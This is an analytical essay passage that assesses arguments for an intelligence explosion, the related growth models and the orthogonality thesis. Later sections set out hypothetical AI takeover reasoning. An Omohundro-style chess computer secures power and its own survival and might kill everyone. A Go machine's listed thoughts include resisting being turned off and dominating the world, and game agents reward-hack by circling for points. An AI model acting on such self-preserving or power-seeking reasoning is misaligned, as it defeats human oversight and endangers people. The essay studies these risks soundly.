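Fourth, growth faces physical constraints. Packing more transistors into the same area requires more energy, and too much energy overheats the chip. New factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad accepts that engineers may find ways around such limits, but he expects growth to slow while they search. Neither he nor Chalmers claims to know how far above human intelligence the physical limits are, so these constraints are better evidence against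 a sudden explosion than against an eventual AI++.

### Transistors and performance

Thorstad's fifth reason concerns the scale used to compare intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years.

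Thorstad thinks many readers will find that implausible, and he cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. He reports that in each case computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

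Whether growth is "only linear" depends on the scale, however. In chess and Go, the measure is the Elo rating. Under the standard Elo formula, a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead to about a hundred to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Its progress can correctly be described as linear in rating or exponential in odds, so the chess and Go results can't show that playing strength "really" grows linearly.

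Thorstad invites defenders to supply other measures that show consistent exponential increases, and says that nobody has yet provided a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. It has grown exponentially for several years and its unit has some practical meaning, but it covers a narrow set of tasks, and the most capable systems now exceed the range it can measure reliably.

Thorstad asks defenders who claim enormous increases in intelligence to say what notion of intelligence makes the claim true. They must then explain why more intelligence in that same sense brings a proportionate increase in design ability, and why machines with a great deal of it would have extraordinary powers. A new measure alone therefore wouldn't meet his challenge. If "intelligence" means transistor count, the 33-million-fold increase is real, but it clearly hasn't made computers 33 million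 times better at designing computers. A defender who used that sense for past growth and another for future powers would be equivocating.

Thorstad also considers scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as developers increase its data, computing power and size. He observes that the standard curves fall short of the proportionality Chalmers needs. The same caution about units applies here, because these laws predict a measure of error, not how much a given reduction in it improves a model's ability to design its successor.

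### The Turing example and the charge of equivocation

Chalmers offers one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis, in what Thorstad calls the observational argument. Relatively small differences in design capacity among humans seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers concludes that a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities could well lead to an increase of much more than 10% in the next generation.

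He objects that it generalises from a single point to a whole curve. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held at some moment in the history of computing and still deny that it will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Turing was also working when the field was new and easy discoveries remained, which is when we would least expect diminishing returns.

Thorstad's other objection is that the argument "equivocates between intelligence and design capacities". According to the thesis, more intelligence brings more ability to design. The example shows only that a difference in design ability led to a difference in the resulting machines. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the thesis.

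Chalmers could try to repair the argument by using "design capacity" throughout. The Turing example would then have to show that a small lead in design capacity produced machines with a large lead in design capacity. Thorstad answers that Turing's machines may have had no design capacity. He also questions whether the difference between Turing and an average person was small, since Turing's achievements are evidence that it was large.

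Turing and an average person are close together on a scale that runs from a mouse to a superintelligence, but very far apart on a scale based on what each of them could design. The claim that "a small difference in designers makes a large difference in designs" compares a gap between people with a gap between machines, and the example gives no common unit for measuring them.

The charge of equivocation is therefore fair, but it applies only to this one argument for the proportionality thesis. The thesis itself openly links intelligence to design capacity, as a bridging premise should. Thorstad's main objection to the singularity hypothesis is that it lacks support, and he writes in the published abstract that it rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". In his 2022 working paper, he had made the stronger claim that the assumptions were "implausible".

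The stronger claim remains in parts of the published version. Thorstad writes that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, and later calls the hypothesis improbable. Poor arguments for a hypothesis don't make it false, so these statements depend on his reasons for expecting growth to slow and his view that the hypothesis starts with a low probability. A reader who initially thought an explosion was fairly likely could accept every criticism of the Turing example and still not share his conclusion.

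### Replies to Thorstad

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer Thorstad and other sceptics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They describe the singularity hypothesis as positing a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, without mentioning general intelligence or machines orders of magnitude beyond us. They distinguish a weak version from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it and is less open to the sceptics' objections.

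They aren't equivocating, because they state the distinction openly. But Thorstad criticizes the strong version, and a good case for the weak one doesn't answer that criticism. They argue for the strong version with empirical evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for rapid growth.

Readers of a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the model's default assumption that doubling computing power doubles the effective research staff. One objected that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in accuracy. Kirk-Giannini replied that accuracy on one task is the wrong comparison, because extra copies of an AI researcher would work on different tasks at the same time. He added that a company that expands has to hire progressively weaker candidates, while every copy of a talented researcher is as good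 as the first. The reader answered that five copies of a chatbot don't produce ideas five times as good.

Both sides may be right because they use different scales. Twice as many copies of a system could complete twice as many tasks without doubling the quality of the best idea. Which scale matters depends on whether the next advance in AI needs many routine experiments or one exceptional insight.

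The readers also checked r, the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of research effort, which is close to a measurable form of the proportionality thesis. For software that solves linear programming problems, a standard kind of optimisation problem, one reader took the original study's central estimate to be 1.077, while Kirk-Giannini preferred a simpler calculation that gives 1.66. He agreed that the draft had misprinted the lower end of the 90% interval, which should run from 0.82 to 2.42. Values above 1 favour accelerating growth in models of this kind, so the interval allows for either acceleration or slowdown. It also applies to only one kind of software, whose speed has a natural unit that general intelligence lacks.

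*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* proposes a more modest defence. It accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that recursive self-improvement could credibly produce changes in AI models that matter for safety within a short time. This claim needs no δ and no single scale of intelligence, since developers could test separately for each dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems. It also differs from Chalmers's conclusion, because a model could acquire such an ability while remaining far below AI++. Evidence for the modest claim is therefore not enough to show that gains in intelligence will keep adding up.

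## Check which kind of growth “explosion” and “singularity” refer to

Writers use "explosion" and "singularity" for very different kinds of growth, though both words suggest something about its speed. Gains in intelligence that keep adding up may still add up slowly. A savings account that pays 2% a year also compounds, but it grows too slowly to be called an explosion.

Chalmers separates three senses of "singularity":

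- Loose: technology changes faster and faster, with unpredictable consequences.
- Moderate: an intelligence explosion occurs through Good's mechanism.
- Strict: speed and intelligence become infinite at some point in time.

Throughout his paper, he uses the moderate sense, which requires neither infinite growth nor faster computers. Hutter instead uses "singularity" only for infinite change in a finite time, and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond human level.

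An argument can shift from one sense of "singularity" to another. Someone might show that technology is changing ever faster, call this a singularity, and conclude that machines will soon be designing more intelligent successors. That conclusion requires a singularity in the moderate sense, but the evidence supports only the loose sense, which accelerating progress in genetics would also satisfy.

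### The speed explosion

Much of the drama in popular accounts comes from a separate argument about speed, which Solomonoff set out in 1985 and Yudkowsky restated more briefly in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years. Once AI systems of human level do the research, each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next one. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on.

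Hutter quotes a longer version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which the meaning of "years" shifts. Speed doubles "every two years", then "every two years of work", then "every two subjective years of work". A subjective year is the amount of thinking a human researcher does in a year, however long a machine takes to do it. The historical trend is in calendar years, during which people also built factories, tested chips and spent more and more on research. The argument therefore needs the extra premise that progress depends only on researchers' thinking time, but a machine that thinks much faster than an engineer would still have to wait for factories to be built.

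Chalmers combines the speed explosion with an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The generations take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … calendar years, which adds up to four. Within four years there would be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level, which would be a singularity in the strict sense.

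The explosion here comes mainly from the speed-up, not the 10% gains in intelligence. A day and a half before the four years are up, ten generations have passed, and the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Without the speed-up, every generation would take two calendar years, and 10% per generation would be ordinary growth of about 4.9% a year. A hundredfold rise in intelligence requires 49 such gains, so it would take 98 years.

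Chalmers's amplification premise allows "decades" for the step from AI+ to AI++, and 98 years fits that word only loosely. Anyone who expects the step to take months also has to defend the speed explosion, because the speed and intelligence explosions are logically independent. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop both before infinity, but he still thinks speed and intelligence could go far beyond human levels in a relatively short time.

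### Whether faster thought is greater intelligence

Chalmers stipulates that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence. Hutter finds it hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence, and asks what an explosion would look like from inside and from outside. He imagines a society of software agents in a virtual world, running on computers that keep getting faster.

If the agents and their world speed up at the same rate, the agents notice nothing, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If only the agents speed up, they have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information. If the extra computing power is used to add agents, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society as a whole might.

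Outside observers would first see the agents acting faster. They could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually the activity might look like random noise, as perfectly compressed information does. Hutter doubts that the observers would still connect it with intelligence. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither the observers nor the agents experience one.

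In Chalmers's argument, whether a uniform speed-up counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition of intelligence, not on what anyone experiences. It doesn't count if intelligence excludes speed. If the agents did become more intelligent, they could discover this by retaking old tests. Hutter's example is more useful as a warning against treating speed as evidence of intelligence. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, computers could get faster forever, but intelligence would stop rising once the agents played perfectly.

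Hutter also considers a society with fixed computing power. He thinks an intelligence explosion there is implausible, even if the agents improve their algorithms. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 is about whether better algorithms could cause an explosion without more computing power.

### Three growth curves

People often sum up the intelligence explosion by saying that more intelligent systems improve faster. That description fits at least three very different kinds of growth. Let I be a system's intelligence, starting at 1, and let dI/dt be the rate at which it rises. The constant k is 0.1 a year.

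| Rate of improvement | I after 5 years | I after 9 years | I after 10 years | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dI/dt = k√I | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 180 years |
| dI/dt = kI | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 46 years |
| dI/dt = kI² | 2 | 10 | No finite value | 9.9 years |

In every row, a system with an intelligence of 2 improves faster than one with an intelligence of 1. But only kI² leads to a singularity in the strict sense, and with k√I even a hundredfold rise in intelligence takes 180 years.

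"Accelerating growth" is ambiguous in a similar way. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, measured in units, from relative growth, measured in percentages. With k√I, the system gains more units each year, but its percentage growth falls. With kI (exponential growth), the percentage stays constant. The percentage rises only with kI². Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

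### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a general formula for the speed of an intelligence explosion:

Rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The equation is therefore true more or less by definition, and any forecast depends on what the forecaster assumes about the two quantities.

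Suppose the system does its own design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the result is the kI curve. If it rises in proportion to √I, the result is the k√I curve, and if it falls as 1/I, the result is the kI² curve. Bostrom uses this last assumption in a model where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

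To support the assumption, he supposes that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. That rate would roughly match software advances and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If constant effort produces larger and larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I.

Thorstad objects that this misreads history. Computers did not double in intelligence whenever their hardware doubled, and semiconductor research effort rose eighteenfold rather than staying constant. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. He finds some of Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible, such as the idea that engineers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, but says they give no reason to expect the gains to continue. Others, such as the idea that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, he says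 only restate the hope of an explosion.

Thorstad's point about effort also involves a shift of meaning. The effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but recalcitrance is the effort per unit. Each doubling adds as many transistors as the chip already has, and that number rose about two-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If transistors are the unit, recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as Bostrom supposed.

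Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other point, about how intelligence relates to hardware. If each doubling of transistors adds one unit of intelligence, recalcitrance did rise eighteenfold.

### A trilemma about the word "singularity"

Some critics want to abandon the word altogether. A philosophical trilemma from 2023 offers believers in the singularity three options:

- If "singularity" is literal, it refers to a point where some quantity becomes infinite. Such points appear in equations but probably never in nature. For example, a simple formula gives water an infinite speed directly over the centre of a drain.
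- If the word is a metaphor for a radical transformation, the case for it rests on exponential trends such as Moore's law. The same data also fit an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, so they can't show that a singularity is coming.
- If the word is meaningless, so is the claim that there will be a singularity.

Few defenders would dispute the objection to the literal sense. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the researchers whose growth model it extends don't forecast unlimited progress either. They treat the infinity as a sign that their equations no longer apply.

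Only the metaphorical option might threaten Chalmers's moderate sense. Under the trilemma, his position counts as almost literal, and he must choose between the literal and the metaphorical. But "metaphorical" changes meaning partway through. At first it covers every meaningful sense short of literal infinity, while the objection applies only to people who expect exponential growth because past trends were exponential. Chalmers's moderate sense refers to a particular mechanism with a large but finite result. He also doesn't rely on hardware trends, which he says are a poor guide because software is the bigger bottleneck.

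An S-shaped curve is also compatible with an intelligence explosion. Suppose intelligence starts at 1, grows at about 10% a year, and levels off towards a ceiling of 1,000. It passes 100 after about 47 years, only a year later than it would with no ceiling. With a ceiling of 50, it never reaches 100. Levelling off prevents superintelligence only if the ceiling is too low, and the trilemma doesn't show that it is.

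The objection does succeed against anyone who relies on trends alone. After ten years, intelligence would be 2.71 with the ceiling of 1,000 and 2.63 with the ceiling of 50, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. The moderate sense can still be defended, but only by using the proportionality thesis or something like it.

### Generation time

Many economic models of AI progress use the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A measures the level of AI technology. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time, so in these models any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity in the strict sense.

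Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. He considers this exception narrow only if we ignore the generation time, which is the time the feedback loop takes to get from one system to its improved successor.

The equations treat improvement as continuous, as if a system could use each tiny gain immediately. Real AI systems improve in steps. Suppose the system on the kI² curve improves only once a year, by 0.1 × I². Its intelligence is 6.1 after ten years instead of infinite, 398 after fourteen, and more than 16,000 after fifteen. Growth is extremely fast, but there is no singularity, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

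Ord proves that growth in steps leads to a singularity only if it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do this. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit.
2. The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

Chalmers's combined example meets both conditions, and would still meet them if each generation gained a fixed amount instead of 10%. Without the doubling of speed, each generation would still take two years, and no gains, however large, could produce a singularity in the strict sense. A singularity in the moderate sense does not depend on the speed explosion.

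Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software around its language model, take only seconds, but they would probably run out of improvements unless the model itself changed. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to design. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as machines take over the research, settle into faster exponential growth once generation times stop shrinking, and then level off.

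Rising growth rates therefore don't show that a singularity is approaching. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would still be finite at every date. Progress could still be dangerous without a singularity. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

### Software explosions

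*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition is about pace and doesn't require any particular level of intelligence. The paper focuses on software because developers can use better software almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

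They report central estimates of r, the returns to research effort, of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If AI fully automated the research, r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited, and that shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate and long training runs could slow progress.

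*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers, the kind of case Hutter found implausible. It separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much research AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

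Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates how many times each doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability is measured by the most research that would be possible if AI labour were unlimited. An explosion requires both numbers to be above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both are very uncertain, and an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

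The 49% is not the probability of a singularity in Chalmers's strict sense. In Tadepalli's model, sustained acceleration always leads to infinity in a finite time, but the model is continuous and has no minimum generation time. According to Ord's analysis, growth could keep accelerating without becoming infinite in a finite time if the model had such a minimum.

The 49% isn't the probability of superintelligence either. Ord notes that models in which A stands for efficiency describe an "efficiency explosion", which could mean many more AI researchers that are no more intelligent than before. Tadepalli adds capability, but only as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, which can't exceed 100%. A system could do all of those tasks without being far more intelligent than people, so inferring AI++ from this kind of explosion requires another premise.

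### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power for running AI researchers but leaves out the computing power that research needs for experiments. If the supply for experiments is fixed, an explosion depends on how far extra research labour can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, adding labour can raise research output without limit, but if it is below 1, output has a ceiling however many researchers there are.

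Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the staffing and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will use much more computing power per employee. Their estimate of 2.58 suggests that labour can replace computing power fairly easily.

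They then repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace these experiments at all.

The results differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that experiments at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. "Computing power is a bottleneck" may therefore be false if it refers to the amount of computation and true if it refers to large experiments.

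Whitfill and Wu conclude that if σ is above 1, an explosion is possible provided AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate is secure. Both rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's computing power for research was always a third of its computing power for training. This is a particular problem for the −0.10, because the assumption fixes in advance the number of large experiments each company could run. The 2.58 fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. That is below the crucial value of 1, though only by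 about one standard error. They nonetheless describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. They say it is unclear whether experiments must grow with the largest models. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and AI researchers might learn to make better ones. But small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models.

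## Check the step from superintelligence to danger

Writers who warn of human extinction must add premises to Chalmers's argument about what an AI++ would want and what it could do. These premises use "intelligence" again, so they need the same check as before. Writers can also slip from what is possible to what is likely, and from being clever to having power.

### The two-premise argument

The fullest published charge of equivocation against this part of the argument comes from Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

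1. Singularity claim: there is a realistic prospect of superintelligent AI, which would escape human control.
2. Orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Bostrom words the second premise more carefully. His version has "more or less any" instead of "any", adds "in principle", and is about final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, rather than instrumental goals, which are means to something else. In his best-known example, a superintelligence's only final goal is to make paperclips, so it turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

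Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The singularity claim needs general intelligence, the broad human kind, which they take to include reflecting on one's goals. The usual definition of superintelligence compares it with human ability, which suggests a mind like ours with more of the same. The orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to given goals. Let intelligence₁ be the general kind and intelligence₂ the instrumental kind:

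1. There is a realistic prospect of superintelligent₁ AI, which would escape human control.
2. Any level of intelligence₂ can go with any goals.
3. So AI that is superintelligent in both senses poses an existential risk for humanity.

The premises no longer connect. A defender can't reconnect them just by answering that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because what holds for instrumental intelligence may not hold for general intelligence. For example, any level of strength can go with any level of stamina, but the same isn't true of athletic ability, because it includes stamina as well as strength. Similarly, if general intelligence includes reflecting on goals, it may limit which goals an agent keeps.

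Some readers who discussed the paper with the two philosophers online objected to the word "would" in the singularity claim, because most people who worry about AI believe only that a superintelligence "could" escape human control. The philosophers confirmed that they had meant "would" and agreed that the argument might not need it. Their criticism still applies with "could", because a system must be intelligent in a broad enough sense to be able to escape.

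### General intelligence in both premises

If both premises are about general intelligence, the singularity claim is as plausible as before, but Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, and they expect an intellect far beyond ours to be able to do the same. A defender of the thesis would have to say that the system could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

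This fact about humans shows that a generally intelligent agent can change its goals, but not that it must give up bad ones. Some very clever people have pursued terrible goals all their lives.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since by definition it can do whatever people can do. He leaves open how often it would. He also rejects the idea that it would revise its goals without acting on them, because an AI's goal is simply what it acts to achieve. His defence is that it would almost never revise them:

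1. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems.
2. To decide, it needs a standard for which goal is better.
3. It has not switched yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
4. Switching would nearly always lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its present goal.

There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a paperclip-making AI that meets a more powerful AI, which can read its code and orders it to start preserving ecosystems. The stronger AI will destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip in sight if it refuses, but will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip maker then changes its goal because doing so leaves more paperclips in existence.

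Häggström had already used cases of this kind in a paper with two colleagues, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). The paper distinguishes a strong thesis, that intelligence and goals can combine freely in every environment, from a weak one, that each combination is possible in some environment. These cases refute only the strong thesis. An argument about danger depends on an intermediate claim, that harmful goals can last in environments like ours.

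The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the AI couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must never have been to maximise paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This comes close to making his view true by definition, since no change of mind could count as a change of final goal. He later admitted that the answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal.

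### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis stands, but the singularity claim becomes doubtful. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is already superhuman at it and threatens nobody. Müller and Cannon explain this by its "frame", the range of things a system treats as relevant to its task, which for a game-playing program is the board.

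The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that is not limited in this way. It is told to maximise its chess performance, and it works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would all help. It might then conclude that the safest plan is to kill everyone.

Müller and Cannon argue that such a machine has more than instrumental intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. In their view, the chess computer thinks like the general. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame that far would stop before questioning the goal of winning at chess, and they call a line drawn there "arbitrary".

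However, the general gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war. She has revised an instrumental goal to serve a higher one, and the chess computer does the same when it secures its electricity. Questioning whether the war is worth winning would be a different kind of thought. A defender can therefore make a non-arbitrary distinction between reasoning about means, however broadly, and changing the end they serve.

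Häggström goes further and says that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can hardly think of an aspect of it that would not serve some goal. Both premises would then use "intelligence" in the same sense, and there would be no equivocation. But his argument requires only the narrower claim that a system could reason about means well enough to escape human control without acquiring a reason to change its final goal.

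### The thoughts of a Go-playing machine

Müller and Cannon describe a superintelligent Go player and list fourteen thoughts it might have, to show how odd the imagined machine is. They say the argument for existential risk requires the machine to have access to four of these thoughts but not the other ten. The table paraphrases some of the thoughts.

| Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|
| I can rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose | It is more honourable to win by playing better |
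| I can't win if someone turns me off | I am responsible for what I do |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances | Dominating the world may cause suffering |
| I should kill all humans to improve my chances | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal |

Müller and Cannon doubt that any notion of intelligence is broad enough to include the left-hand column and narrow enough to exclude the right.

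Häggström replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, so all fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible. That doesn't make them all strongly accessible, because intelligence also helps an agent reject falsehoods. For example, a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

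He then argues that some of the thoughts on the right are false from the machine's point of view. If its only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. Killing everyone would have a utility of zero if the number of wins stayed the same.

"Utility" also has two senses here. In decision theory, it is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome, while in Jeremy Bentham's ethics it is pleasure minus pain. When readers asked about another thought on the list, the two philosophers explained that they had meant Bentham's sense. Killing everyone probably does have negative utility in that sense, and the machine should be able to work this out. Häggström covers this case as well, arguing that the machine could agree that killing everyone would reduce the world's pleasure minus suffering, or break more of the Ten Commandments, and do it anyway because its goals involve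 neither.

That world domination may cause suffering is a factual prediction, and a superintelligence should be able to make it. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept this, because the thesis is about which goals an intelligent system can have and doesn't restrict what the system can consider or believe. The dispute is therefore about whether moral beliefs would change what the machine does.

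### Moral truth and moral motivation

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might repair the argument. One is relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other. If that were true, even a general intelligence would have no grounds for revising its goals. They object that people who warn about AI neither state this assumption nor justify it. They add that relativism would reduce the warning to "this is a risk in my ethics", with no way to discuss whose ethics is better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that there are objective moral truths, but he still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

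The other assumption is that the machine could know what it ought to do and have no motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon say this would need a substantial defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. In a later reply, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that this is what the thesis meant all along. The thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, which doesn't require it to be independent of skill in moral reasoning. A superintelligence might therefore excel at moral reasoning and still want only to make paperclips.

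Häggström concedes that his own reasoning would mostly fail if three disputed claims were all true:

- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, as he uses the term: any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Moral internalism: any such agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maker would probably discover the true morality and adopt it. People might still be in danger, because the true morality might not favour them. For example, if only the total amount of pleasure matters, the machine would have a moral reason to replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom discussed this possibility and suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other galaxies are used to produce pleasure.

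Many specialists accept parts of this combination. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of philosophers who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were divided on internalism, with 41% for it and 45% for the opposing view.

Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't protect anyone, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine tells us that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist will say the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that doesn't stop it. "Judging that killing is wrong" can mean giving the right answer to a moral question, or it can mean giving that answer and being motivated by it. Superintelligence guarantees only the right answer, while internalism applies only to judgements that include the motivation. Anyone who combines the two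 to show that a superintelligence must behave well has equivocated on "judge".

Häggström ends by treating his three claims as uncertain. The chance that they are true makes catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out, so he concludes that superintelligent AI still poses a risk. This argument supports his conclusion only if "risk" means any probability above zero. But he says he doesn't mean a tiny probability, and he puts the risk to humanity from AI over the next hundred years at about 10%. That figure depends on arguments he makes elsewhere.

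### What each side has to defend

Once the two senses of "intelligence" are distinguished, each side has to defend a claim about minds. Müller and Cannon need the premise that any intelligence broad enough to escape human control would also tend to give up goals that harm us. Human reflection supports this premise only weakly, because people who reflect on ethics often end up disagreeing. Even a machine that eventually reflected its way to better goals could do irreversible damage first.

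Häggström and Dung need the premise that a machine could keep a harmful final goal as its intelligence grew. People seem to change their final goals, which suggests that a machine might too. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Alternatively, machines may differ from us because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify, and it can become excellent at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this collected points. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the ability to solve a broad range of real-world problems.

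*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the idea that rationality gives an agent reason to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning the goal is not a failure of this kind. This may show that a rational machine is permitted to drop its goal, but Häggström's mechanism is about what the machine would choose. A machine that picks actions by predicting how many paperclips will result would still rank "stop wanting paperclips" near the bottom. Even if it did drop the goal, its new goal could be just as harmful.

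### From possible minds to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis can also change meaning without any change in the word "intelligence". It has at least three readings:

- Possibility: a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, so it wouldn't automatically be kind.
- Substantial chance: there is a serious probability that a superintelligence would have goals that harm us.
- Independence: intelligence tells us nothing about goals, and because nearly all possible goals are bad for us, a superintelligence would almost certainly be hostile.

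Bostrom's phrase "in principle" supports reading the orthogonality thesis only as a claim about what is possible. But readers who know the word "orthogonal" from statistics may take it to mean "uncorrelated", which suggests that intelligence and goals are independent. Someone can then defend the thesis as a possibility when challenged, but use it as a near certainty when arguing that disaster is coming.

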